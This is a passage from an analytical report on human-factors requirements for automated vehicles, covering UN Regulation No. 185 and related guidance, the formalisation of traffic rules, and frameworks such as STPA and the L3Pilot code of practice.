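2. If the car has detected the markings and the sign, and is near them, there is a valid crossing.
3. If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian is near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
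4. If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car shall keep its lane and stop.

Finally, a program checks the rules for contradictions, and experts judge whether the behaviour is right. The example shows why the experts' check is essential. In the first scenario, the pedestrian steps onto the crossing, and the rules make the car stop. In the second, the pedestrian crosses the road between the car and the crossing, a short distance from the crossing. The rules contain no contradiction, but under them the car continues at its desired speed and hits the pedestrian.

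The cause was the word "near". In the legal analysis, the researchers had treated both pedestrians as "near" the crossing and concluded that the car must stop for both. In the formal rules, "near" covered only the zone beside the crossing. Because the assumption was explicit, they could find it and remove the restriction on position. But the car now stops for anyone on the pavement close to a crossing, including people who are only waiting for a friend. Salem and colleagues suggest adding the pedestrian's posture to the rules. A team would then need research on pedestrians to learn which postures indicate an intention to cross.

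The researchers evaluated the method against nine requirements drawn from earlier literature. They report that it meets five, including consistency and a clear link to people's needs. They did not test how well it adapts to changing needs, and it doesn't yet identify the abilities a vehicle must have. They compared manoeuvres in words rather than numbers, and described scenarios at only one level of detail. The example covers two scenarios and a small part of one country's traffic law, all entered by hand, and it is not yet known how much work a whole city would take.

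The method helped lawyers and engineers understand each other. Salem and colleagues report that both could work with the idea of a "fact", and that simple diagrams linking facts to manoeuvres helped lawyers correct the rules. User studies could in principle serve as sources, as laws do, but the example doesn't include any.

### Competency lists and rules written in logic

A list of behavioural competencies is simpler. A competency is the ability to cope with traffic conditions the vehicle will regularly meet, and the car industry already uses the idea. A list makes it easy to spot anything a team has forgotten, such as crossings or roadworks. But an entry like "yields to pedestrians at crossings" would not have settled what to do about the person crossing the road just before one. Salem and colleagues want specifications to show which competencies a vehicle needs, so the two approaches should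 complement each other, but the group has not yet connected them.

Sartor and colleagues instead write the traffic rules themselves in logic. They use Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into the programming language Prolog. People can read the rules, and a vehicle can query them. They began with the rules on junctions in the UK Highway Code and tried them in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, where monitoring programs record possible violations.

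Rule 171, for example, requires drivers to stop at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap. In the simulation, a car approaching the sign has to stop, and then checks the rules to determine whether it may enter the junction. The system can list the steps behind its conclusion, which would help investigators after a crash.

Stopping is easy to put into logic, but a "safe gap" is not. The Highway Code uses "MUST" for legal duties, while most of its other rules describe good driving in phrases such as "take extra care". Sartor and colleagues accept that a machine may need extra common-sense rules to interpret such phrases. Salem and colleagues criticise earlier translations of traffic law into logic because the formulas hide the developers' assumptions. Logical English reduces this problem by staying close to the original wording. But if a developer sets a safe gap at five seconds, the list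 of steps can show that the car applied that number, not why the developer chose it.

### What agreement on words would change

Suppose two manufacturers use the same definition of a space-sharing conflict and the same kind of recordings. One reports that pedestrians step back in 4% of conflicts, and the other reports 6%. If they tested in similar places, a buyer or regulator can compare the two cars, which would be impossible if each company used its own definition. But the comparison doesn't show whether 4% is acceptable. As with surprise, setting that limit requires data from people.

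A missing term can also keep a problem out of the tests. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, existing regulations and standards cover collision avoidance, accident rates and traffic law, but not the mental effort that automated vehicles demand from the drivers around them. If that effort had an agreed name and definition, tests could include it, and experiments with drivers would then be needed to determine how much is too much.

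## How do regulators state these requirements and judge whether they are met?

Regulators state most of these requirements in words and leave the numbers to the manufacturer. Under the United Nations rules adopted in June 2026, an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver and must not disrupt traffic unreasonably. The manufacturer explains how it interprets those phrases and argues that its vehicle satisfies them, and an assessor decides whether the argument is good enough. The rules can therefore cover very different vehicles, but two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same vehicle.

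### Two instruments with different legal effects

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in which governments agree common technical rules for vehicles, adopted two instruments on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules apply to SAE Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The drafters wanted the same technical requirements in both instruments, but needed two because countries belong to two international agreements that work differently.

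UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement. Authorities in countries that apply a regulation under this agreement approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale and recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer that obtains approval in one country should not need to repeat the process in another. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

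Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that does not provide for shared approvals. It affects manufacturers only when a country writes it into national law. This suits the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA, the American regulator, requested public comment on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) and is also updating its own voluntary guidance. China's representative told the UN working party on automated vehicles that China was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft.

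The voting rules differ too. As the European Commission (2025) explains, a qualified majority can adopt a proposal under the 1958 agreement, but the other requires consensus. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the global regulation and three abstained.

Regulation No. 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of countries object. The formal notice, dated 30 July, gives them six months to do so (United Nations, 2026). As of December 2026, no manufacturer can hold an approval under the regulation. In June, UN News (2026) expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation No. 185.

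### What the provisions require

The comparison with a competent and careful human driver applies to the system's safety as a whole. The UN is preparing a guidance and interpretation document to help manufacturers and authorities apply such phrases. One text for it, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the human driver as a general concept for comparison. Manufacturers have to explain how they determine and apply this concept and allow for differences between countries. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, such as the models in UN Regulation No. 157, or use a behaviour-based approach. The text does not presume that any one approach is better.

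This freedom makes results hard to compare. One manufacturer might show that its car avoids every crash a simulated driver avoids, while another might show that its car crashes less often per mile than people do in the same city. Both could satisfy the requirement, but a buyer could not tell from these results which car was safer.

Several provisions concern other road users. SAE International proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, on collisions during the manufacturer's road tests or the assessor's own tests. Under this guidance, the manufacturer must analyse the root cause and, if the system played a role, show before approval that it has dealt with the causes. Even with a recording of the collision, someone has to decide whether the system helped cause it, for example if the automated car braked for a shadow and the driver behind ran into it.

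Even the definition of "other road user" is unsettled. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a non-governmental group, proposed adding animals to it. The draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether including animals in the definition would require a vehicle to respond to insects. The working party postponed the question to a later meeting.

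One provision covers what the system must show the person inside the vehicle while the system is driving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the Netherlands and the UK proposed explaining that "while" means continuous information, for example through ambient lighting or a change in the dashboard's colour, that is sufficient for the user to take over. A tester can see whether the light stays on, but finding out whether it is sufficient requires a study of people taking over.

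Another provision describes when a user is "suitably engaged" to drive again. The user's gaze must be on "the driving task relevant area". Proposed guidance divides this area into seven zones, including the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display, but does not specify whether a user should have looked at one zone or several. A glance through the windscreen may be enough on an empty motorway, but not immediately before a lane change.

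| Provision | What a test or recording can show | What an assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| As safe as a competent and careful human driver | Whether the vehicle avoids a crash in a given scenario | Whether the comparison is a fair one and the scenarios cover enough |
| Collisions during testing | Whether a collision happened | Whether the system helped to cause it |
| Unreasonable disruption of traffic | How much other vehicles slowed down, and for how long | Whether that was unreasonable |
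| Continuous information for the user | Whether the signal stays on | Whether people can take over safely with it |
| Suitably engaged user | Which zones the user looked at | Whether those were the right zones for the situation |

The regulation's requirements and assessment provisions don't always match. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper that, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, identified requirements with no specific assessment provision and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. The UK asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, the manufacturer and the assessor have to work out what would count as evidence.

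### "Unreasonable disruption" at a junction

The provision on disrupting traffic is a good test of how useful guidance can be, because almost any turn disrupts somebody. When a car turns across a busy road, an oncoming driver may have to slow down. If this always broke the rule, an automated car might wait at the junction until the road was empty, which would delay the drivers behind it.

On 28 April 2026 the UK proposed new guidance on this provision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the proposal rephrased one passage in terms of allowing normal interaction rather than preventing it, and softened another about what other road users have to do by putting "may technically" before the verb. It was meant to clarify that a vehicle may join a road from a slip road, slow down for traffic lights or wait at a turn without breaking the rule, even though others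 must adapt their speed.

An assessor who accepts the guidance can't fail a vehicle merely because another driver had to slow down for it. The proposal also protects the manufacturer from building a car so cautious that it never turns.

The guidance doesn't specify how much slowing down is normal. Suppose an automated car turns in front of an oncoming driver who is doing 50 km/h. If the driver slows to 40 km/h over two seconds, the deceleration is about 1.4 m/s², which most people would hardly notice. Slowing to 20 km/h in the same time requires about 4.2 m/s², which is hard braking. The guidance names ordinary manoeuvres, so it doesn't distinguish between these two cases, which involve the same manoeuvre. The assessor also has to decide how long a car may wait at a turn before the queue behind it becomes unreasonable, and whether that limit should be the same in Naples and Oslo.

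A manufacturer could close much of this gap itself. It could record human drivers turning at similar junctions, measure how hard each turn makes oncoming traffic brake, and commit its vehicle to staying below the 95th percentile. The assessor would then have a number to check, but would still need to judge whether the junctions were similar and whether the 95th percentile was a sensible choice.

The guidance can't replace that judgement, because it introduces no new obligations, and it is also unfinished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the working party sent a revised version to the World Forum for its November 2026 session, with a possible vote in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 could therefore be in force for several weeks before its guidance has official status.

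Under mutual recognition, if one country's authority accepts hard braking by oncoming drivers as normal, its approval can carry over to countries whose authorities would have refused it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from elsewhere. The UK answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. A manufacturer that can choose where to apply has a reason to prefer a lenient authority, unless all authorities judge alike. The UN has set up workshops on implementation, which first met in October 2026, partly to make authorities' judgements more consistent.

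### How a manufacturer shows that it complies

Regulators judge compliance using a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the automated driving system (ADS) regulations rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

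A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this approach with "a single, bright-line performance metric". For the junction above, the manufacturer might claim that its car doesn't disrupt traffic unreasonably when turning. It could support the claim with simulated turns, recordings from real roads and a study in which drivers judged the turns. The assessor would look for what the argument leaves out, such as turns at night or in front of cyclists.

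To help find such omissions, the European Commission proposed guidance on coverage, meaning how much of the vehicle's intended use the evidence addresses. An assessor can look at the operating environment, the vehicle's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. The Commission warns that none of these alone can establish coverage. A manufacturer could test every listed competency, but only in dry weather.

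The audit looks at the organisation instead of the vehicle, including who is responsible for safety, how staff are trained and how information travels. The last of these is relevant to the complaint of the Swedish practitioners, whose findings about people never reached the engineers. However, a July 2026 proposal on the guidance would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one that focuses on whether channels exist. A similar proposal on training would replace the expectation that companies actively develop competence with a check for training plans. Auditors can more easily check that a channel or a plan exists, but the Swedish companies lost knowledge even though they had channels.

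Testing takes place in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests, choosing scenarios based on the safety case. These scenarios may fall inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the manufacturer has specified for the system. The confirmatory tests check only a sample of the safety case, so passing them supports the manufacturer's evidence only for the scenarios tested.

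Guidance on how many people to include in tests with human participants is uneven. One of the Commission's proposals would have participants reflect the range of people likely to use the system, not only engineers, and encourages manufacturers to provide calculations that justify the number of participants. Another, on testing how the system's fallback works, removed references to the number of users and to statistical methods. A manufacturer could therefore face detailed questions about its sample in one part of the safety case and none in another. Sample size matters because if one user in twenty fails to take over, a test with ten people has about a 60% chance of producing no failures.

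After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report certain events. Every vehicle must carry a system that records safety-relevant data. The Commission has studied which measurements could serve as early warnings, using a US dataset of everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored how well measurements separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832.

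Such measurements could reveal a car that repeatedly gets too close to others. They would be less useful for detecting whether it startles people, because they measure closeness rather than what people expect. To monitor human-factors requirements after release, manufacturers will also need other signals, such as complaints, sudden reactions by people nearby or occupants grabbing the controls.

### Rules with numbers

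UN Regulation No. 171, on driver control assistance systems, shows the other way of writing a rule, which is to set a measurable limit. The driver remains responsible throughout, so the system has to detect inattention and warn the driver within a set time. An engineer can test this by having a driver look away and timing the warning. If the limit is five seconds, a warning after 5.1 seconds fails, regardless of who runs the test. The regulation also has an annex of physical test specifications, so manufacturers know in advance much of what an assessor will do.

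Timing the warning does not measure the driver's attention. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else, and may be driving very well while glancing briefly at a mirror. Setting a good time limit requires research on how long people can look away before the danger rises.

The newer rules do not set equally exact timing for the handover from an automated system. In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed adding warnings that start with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and become stronger if the user does not re-engage within "an expected time". An engineer could easily check that the signals are present. But each manufacturer would still determine the expected time, so a sleepy user might get the second warning much later in one car than in another.

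The same group pointed out that the existing text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Until it does, even a limit in seconds would be of little use, because two engineers could start timing at different moments. The group proposed that an early notice telling the user to get ready should not count as the start.

A separate draft proposal requires marker lamps at the front and rear, in countries that choose to use them, to show other road users that the automated system is on. Japan has proposed requirements for the lamps' position, brightness and visibility from different angles, all of which a laboratory can measure. Japan also cited surveys in four countries in which about 70% of respondents supported making automated driving distinguishable from manual driving from the outside. The surveys show support for the idea, but not that seeing the lamp helps people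 predict what a car will do. If drivers tend to follow automated cars more closely, the lamp may even encourage them to do so by identifying those cars.

### The United Kingdom's safety principles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe enough to drive itself in Great Britain. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for road safety to improve overall. In June 2025, the government called for evidence on how to write the principles, and it planned to bring the Act fully into operation in the second half of 2027.

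The standard in the Act is nearly the same as the UN's and has the same measurement problem. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average human driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. Others argued that a standard must be measurable, or asked who would bear the risk. An automated car could be safer than human drivers on average but more dangerous for cyclists, which a single overall figure would hide. Safety principles could guard against this by requiring separate results for each group of road users.

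### Words or numbers?

The best argument for stating rules in words rather than numbers is that nobody can foresee every vehicle or situation. A braking limit that suits a family car may be dangerous for a bus with standing passengers. A rule for vehicles cutting in doesn't cover a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A rule such as "do not disrupt traffic unreasonably" can also stay valid through several generations of hardware, and the UN group that will revise the regulations has instructions to keep them performance-based and technology-neutral.

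A wrong number in a regulation can also do harm for years. For example, Olleja and colleagues found that the simulated driver in Regulation No. 157 often brakes later than real drivers do.

Numerical rules let outsiders check the result and give every manufacturer the same test. Rules stated in words favour companies that can afford large safety teams and argue well. They also allow an awkward requirement to be left out of the assessment. ETSC criticised draft European rules for this, because they required a vehicle to anticipate events but did not explicitly include anticipation in the assessment. This is a serious omission for other road users, who benefit when a car slows early.

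Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera image to steering, which may strengthen the case for numerical limits. Japan has told the UN group that it is hard to see how such a system reaches its decisions, or to reproduce them after an accident. A safety case depends on the manufacturer being able to explain why the vehicle behaves well. If the manufacturer can't, the assessor has to rely more on measuring what the vehicle does and comparing the results with set limits.

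The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles already combine performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer, because the systems are so complex. Human-factors requirements should probably set numerical limits where studies of people support them, as with the timing of a warning, and use words where they don't yet, as with disruption at junctions. But a manufacturer relying on a verbal requirement should have to declare its own measure, its limit and the human data behind them. Regulators could then compare these declarations, check which limits predicted problems on the road, and make those common rules.

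They will have opportunities to do so. The UN group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda includes interactions with other road users and how to assess the competent and careful driver. The group expects to draft amendments by January 2028 and finalise them by January 2029.

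## Which frameworks have been proposed for capturing human-factors requirements, and what supports them?

A manufacturer that has to choose and defend its own limits first needs to identify its vehicle's human-factors requirements and record them while engineers can still act on them. Researchers and car makers have proposed several frameworks for this. Some organise the work inside a company, and others help a team think of requirements it would have missed. The support for them is mostly expert opinion and worked examples. One experiment, on a display for adaptive cruise control, measured an effect on drivers, but none of the studies compares vehicles developed with and without a framework.

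### A plan for handling requirements

*Defining Requirements Strategies in Agile* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2022) proposed the requirements strategy, an organisation's plan for how requirements are structured, who owns them and how they enter daily work. It is the equivalent of the test strategy, which many software companies have to set out how they will test their products.

The structural part defines the levels and types of requirement, the templates people fill in, and the links they have to record. For example, a user-story template might have a field for the value to the customer. The organisational part assigns an owner to each type of requirement and identifies who needs training. The part on work and feature flow defines when each piece of information is due, who reviews it, and what a team must finish before calling an item done. The researchers recommend working through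 the parts in this order, which makes sense because a company can't assign an owner to a type of requirement it hasn't defined.

Nothing in the framework is specific to human factors, but it could be applied to requirements such as the limit on abrupt lane changes. The structure would place the limit among the feature requirements, with a field for the study behind it. The organisation would make one product owner responsible for it. The work flow would prevent the lane-change team from closing the item until somebody had checked the limit with passengers.

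The researchers developed the framework at three companies, using 20 interviews and two workshops. All the interviews were outside the car industry, with 11 at a communications-technology company and nine at a maker of smart alarms, where the researchers also ran a workshop. They held the other workshop at an automotive supplier, where they also studied documents and observed the work.

They identified 20 problems and 11 remedies. For example, staff who dealt with customers at the communications company recorded the reasons for a requirement in one software tool. Product owners then broke the requirement down into tasks in another tool, often without copying the reasons across. The matching remedy is that whoever writes a requirement must give the reasons for it, and those reasons must move with it from tool to tool. A human-factors finding can get lost in the same way if the programmer sees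 "200 milliseconds" but not the study of drivers that produced the figure.

Experts at all three companies received the strategies well. This is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the researchers had helped write the strategies, and two of them worked on requirements processes at the automotive supplier. The supplier had already adopted many of the remedies and still had problems, such as different teams making conflicting decisions. Nobody counted problems before and after a company adopted a strategy.

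### What 13 specialists thought

Muhammad and colleagues applied the framework to human factors in 2024. They derived eight propositions from earlier literature. Seven state that a practice helps a company integrate human factors into product development, and one states what such a practice requires. They approached 39 suitable people, found through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and interviewed the 13 who agreed, who came from 12 companies. All knew about human factors and had worked closely with requirements or process design, and 11 had more than ten years of experience.

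The interviews lasted 50 to 60 minutes. The researchers recorded and transcribed them, then marked relevant statements as supporting, rejecting or neutral towards a proposition. Two researchers coded some of the same material and refined their coding rules until they agreed well beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Four of the propositions concern how companies capture and review requirements:

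| Practice said to help | Supported | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| A clear structure for human-factors requirements | 4 | 8 |
| A strong lifecycle model, covering a requirement from first capture through later revisions | 7 | 5 |
| A clearly defined human-factors work stream | 3 | 8 |
| A clear plan for review and reflection | 7 | 5 |

Nobody rejected any of these four. The rejections all concerned traceability, decomposition, and whether people in key roles need human-factors expertise.

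The table gives only a rough indication of support for the propositions. "Neutral" often means that a person described what their company did without saying whether it helped. One interviewee, for example, said that their company reviews its overall workflow and testing, but did not connect this with human factors. The propositions are also hard to disagree with, since few professionals would argue for an unclear structure or a weak lifecycle model. The numbers are small too, with only three people separating seven supporters from four.

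Three people supported a clearly defined work stream for human factors, but this does not mean that they wanted a separate one. The paper quotes two people in support of the proposition, and neither wanted a separate stream. One said that human-factors specialists should work "together with everything else", because separate groups were the existing problem. The other said that their company had no separate streams for human factors, functional safety or cybersecurity.

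The comments are more useful than the counts. On structure, some interviewees liked a central system for requirements that included human factors, others thought the ordinary requirements database was enough, and one did not want any special documentation. One said that companies typically don't document human-factors requirements explicitly at the start, and another warned that developers regard documentation as extra work. On the lifecycle, most liked working in small steps with frequent feedback, but one specialist pointed out that a few big architectural decisions have to be made early and then stay fixed. For instance, later feedback from passengers can't fix steering hardware that is unable to move smoothly enough.

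The study therefore gives a company a range of options and some idea of who might object. It can't show how common each option is, because two-thirds of the people approached did not take part and the rest were not a random sample. It also can't show that any option works, because nobody measured how well the 12 companies integrated human factors. The researchers wanted more participants and concluded that each organisation has to define its own strategy.

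### Questions before requirements

The group's earlier journal paper, which Muhammad's thesis reprints, sets out ten implications from interviews with ten people in industry and two academics. Four of the implications are about who should do the work: development teams should run human-factors experiments, teams should include human-factors expertise, companies should decide strategically what role suppliers play, and somebody should make engineers more aware of human factors. The other six are about capturing knowledge and together form a procedure.

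A team developing automatic lane changes might start with a question from a human-factors expert rather than a finished requirement: how early must the turn signal come on for a driver in the next lane to expect the lane change? The product owner adds the question to the backlog as a user story about something the team needs to learn, alongside the usual stories about what it needs to build. Starting from a checklist or design principle prepared by the expert, the team then tests a prototype on people. This can be a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person performs the function that engineers have not yet built. Once the team has an answer, it writes a system requirement that links the signal timing to the finding, while also writing the software and tests. Finally, it stores the experiment's design and lessons so that other teams can reuse them.

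This procedure's main advantage is that the requirement describes what the team has learned from people, rather than what somebody guessed two years earlier. It also leaves agile teams free to find their own solutions. But test engineers can't check a vehicle against a question, and a team under pressure may release the product before answering it. Each question therefore needs an owner and a deadline, just as a requirement does.

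Checklists have a different weakness, because an expert can only write one on a subject that researchers already understand, such as monitoring drivers.

Practitioners at the Swedish workshop supported some of these steps more than others. Seven of eight agreed that companies should get better at using prototypes for requirements. Only three of seven agreed with putting learning needs into the backlog, and two disagreed. Opinion was evenly split on replacing requirements with questions. The most distinctive part of the procedure therefore had the least support, although the samples were tiny.

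### Hazard analysis with a person in the loop

A requirements strategy gives a team somewhere to put a requirement but does not help it notice one that it has overlooked. A hazard analysis can. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) builds on a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Traditional methods mainly look for components that fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as designed but the parts, or the parts and the people, interact badly. It has four steps:

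1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback. A driver is a controller just as a computer is.
3. For each action, consider whether it could be dangerous if the controller doesn't take it, takes it, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it for too long.
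4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, and write requirements to prevent it.

Working out why a person would do something unsafe is hard, and France (2017) found that STPA gave analysts little guidance on it. France's MIT master's thesis proposed an extension called Engineering for Humans. The analyst considers what the driver believes about the system's state, its behaviour and the surroundings, then how the driver came to believe it, and then how the driver chose what to do. The aim is to explain why an unsafe action could seem reasonable at the time.

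*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016), a collaboration between General Motors and MIT, shows how this works. One unsafe action is the driver not braking when the car is parking itself and the computer fails to react to an obstacle. The table gives some of the paper's explanations for it. The requirements in the right-hand column illustrate what a team might write next.

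| Why the driver doesn't brake | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The driver thinks the system is on, but it has switched itself off | Drivers notice and understand when the system switches itself off |
| The driver thinks the system is reacting properly and will brake | Drivers can tell whether the system has detected an obstacle |
| The driver knows there is an obstacle but not that the car will hit it | The display shows the car's path |
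| The driver knows all this, but doesn't know that the brake pedal still works | Drivers know that they can always brake |
| The driver knows all this, but is still waiting for the system to act | The system warns the driver early if it is not going to brake |

The analysis leads to five different requirements, most of them for the car, whereas a team that stopped at "the driver should have braked" would probably have just added a warning to the manual. The requirements can't be verified until someone determines what proportion of drivers must notice the change, and how quickly. A team can use STPA to identify the studies it needs, but those studies still have to be done.

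The collaboration also compared parking systems at different levels of automation. With a Level 1 system, which only steers, the analysts found 42 possible unsafe actions by the driver and 5 by the computer. With a Level 3 system, which also brakes, accelerates, changes gear and watches for obstacles, they found 44 by the driver and 28 by the computer. More automation added ways for the computer to go wrong without reducing the number for the driver. These counts don't measure risk, because they leave out how likely and how harmful each action is. But they are a good reason to continue human-factors work even when the computer does more of the driving.

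*A System-based Safety Assurance Framework for Human-Vehicle Interactions*, from the University of Warwick, carries the method through to a test. The researchers applied it to a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver, a person who sits in a test vehicle to intervene if necessary. In their example, the safety driver brakes too late for a roundabout because the automated driving system is off. The driver may believe that the system is on, that it will slow the car, and that the roundabout is still far away. One reason could be a reliance on a status display that updates late.

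The researchers turn this explanation into a test scenario by delaying the display as the car approaches the roundabout. They vary details such as the car's speed and its distance from the roundabout. To pass, the driver must neither form the mistaken belief nor rely on the display in the way that would cause it. This is one of the clearest ways to turn a vague worry about confusion into something a team can test. The pass criterion is awkward because instruments can't record what the driver believes. They can record when the driver brakes, but a cautious driver may brake in time despite being completely wrong about the system. Testers therefore have to ask the driver afterwards or infer the belief from where the driver looked.

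STPA can be extended to cover psychological harm as well as physical injury, which brings comfort and trust into the analysis. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety* (2024) counts an action as unsafe if it harms the driver's state of mind. In one example, the car swerves during a lane change and the automated system ignores the driver's request to take over, which makes the driver more stressed. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds a standard model of situation awareness, in which people perceive something, understand it and predict what will happen next.

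*Missing no Interaction* examines STPA as a way to find interactions that a specification has overlooked, including those with other road users. An analyst can treat a cyclist as a controller who decides whether to pass a turning car, and consider why the cyclist might wrongly believe that the car will wait. If the analyst leaves the cyclist out of the control structure, the later steps won't cover the cyclist either. The parking and roundabout examples, however, concern only the person in the driver's seat.

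STPA has a practical advantage because car engineers may already be using it. According to *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, it is suggested as a suitable technique in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its intended function isn't good enough. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) cites Kawabe and Yanagisawa, who analysed how people interact with a four-wheel-drive system and found STPA much faster than the alternatives. Their finding doesn't show that the resulting car was safer.

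Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, warns that analysts who use STPA without much human-factors expertise may miss critical interactions. Harrington's thesis offers them a process that builds in the relevant concepts, but demonstrates it on over-the-counter medical tests, not on vehicles. If a company is short of human-factors experts, STPA may therefore help its engineers raise questions about people that they can't answer with confidence.

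### Displays that show the limits

Ecological interface design starts from the task and the physical limits on it, rather than from things that could go wrong. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990 for complex systems such as power plants. Designers first analyse the system at several levels, from its overall purpose down to its physical parts. They then work out which limits on safe action people need to know about, and what kind of thinking each situation demands. They use this to design a display that shows those limits, so that people don't have to calculate or remember them. For drivers of automated vehicles, Kirsten Revell, Neville Stanton and colleagues proposed a user-centred version in 2018 that combines this analysis with methods for studying users' needs.

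Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee applied ecological interface design to adaptive cruise control in 2007. Such a system has limited braking power, and a driver who doesn't know this may wait too long to intervene. Their display used a changing shape to show the time gap to the car ahead, the time to collision and how fast the gap was closing. In a driving simulator, when traffic became too demanding for the system, drivers with the display switched it off in good time more often than drivers without it. They also braked faster and more consistently when the required braking exceeded the system's limits.

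This is better evidence than the other frameworks have, because it measures what drivers did. But the study compared one display with no display, so it doesn't show that ecological interface design produces better displays than another careful method would. A simulator study also can't show whether drivers would still look at the shape after six months. The approach is narrower than the others because it mainly produces requirements for what the HMI should show. It would do little for passengers who feel sick because the car keeps making small steering corrections.

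### A checklist for the whole industry

*Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea of giving teams questions much further, with 155 main questions on 22 topics. L3Pilot, an EU-funded project with 34 partners, including 13 vehicle manufacturers, produced the code. It concentrates on Level 3 and Level 4 functions for motorways and parking in passenger cars, although Cao, Griffon and colleagues expect much of it to apply elsewhere.

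Each yes-or-no question usually has more detailed sub-questions and belongs to one or more of five phases: definition, choice of concept, design, verification and validation, and the period after production starts. Developers go through the relevant questions in each phase and document their decisions. "No" can be an acceptable answer, but the code strongly recommends recording the reason for not addressing a question. Companies can set up a separate process or add the questions to an existing one.

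The questions on the minimal risk manoeuvre show how the phases work. This manoeuvre is what the car does, such as stopping safely, when it can't continue and the driver doesn't take over. In the definition phase, developers check that they have planned one. While choosing a concept, they check that it specifies when the manoeuvre starts and ends. During design, they check that the sensors can still support the manoeuvre after a fault. In testing, they check that the scenarios account for how surrounding road users react. After production starts, they check that cars reach a safe state.

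One of the code's five categories, human-vehicle integration, covers design guidelines, drivers' awareness of which mode the car is in, driver monitoring, tests with customers, and training. A typical question is whether the design prevents people from switching the system off by accident. Its sub-questions include whether the car can distinguish accidental from deliberate deactivation, and whether there is a fallback if the driver isn't paying attention. Another topic is mixed traffic, and developers also have to consider how the car communicates its driving mode to people outside.

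The code is good at stopping a team from forgetting a subject, and assigning each question to a fixed phase should help an agile team ask it early enough. However, the code explicitly offers no technical solutions. A team can truthfully answer "yes" to the question about surrounding road users after considering only one attentive driver behind the car. The code sets no threshold that would show this to be inadequate, so its value depends on how seriously the team takes the sub-questions and on who reads the answers.

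*Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving* explains that the code's topics on drivers came from literature reviews and workshops. L3Pilot also tested 70 vehicles with more than 750 users in seven countries, but these tests examined automated driving, not the effect of using the code. The code is a credible list of things that go wrong because it reflects the experience of many manufacturers.

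Work on it has continued in Hi-Drive, a later EU project. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists a draft and a final version. CCAM's *Join the Hi-Drive Topical Webinars Series* (2025) announced a public presentation for 24 October 2025 and extended the scope to connected driving functions.

### Choosing between them

The four frameworks differ most in what a team needs at the start and what it has at the end.

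| Framework | What goes in | What comes out | Other road users | Evidence of better products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements strategy | A company's goals, roles and known problems with requirements | Rules for storing, owning and reviewing requirements | Only if the company defines requirements for them | None; experts at three companies liked their strategies |
| STPA with the human extension | A description of who controls what, and the hazards to avoid | Requirements to prevent unsafe actions, and scenarios for testing them | Yes, if the analyst includes them | None; worked examples, and one report that it was faster |
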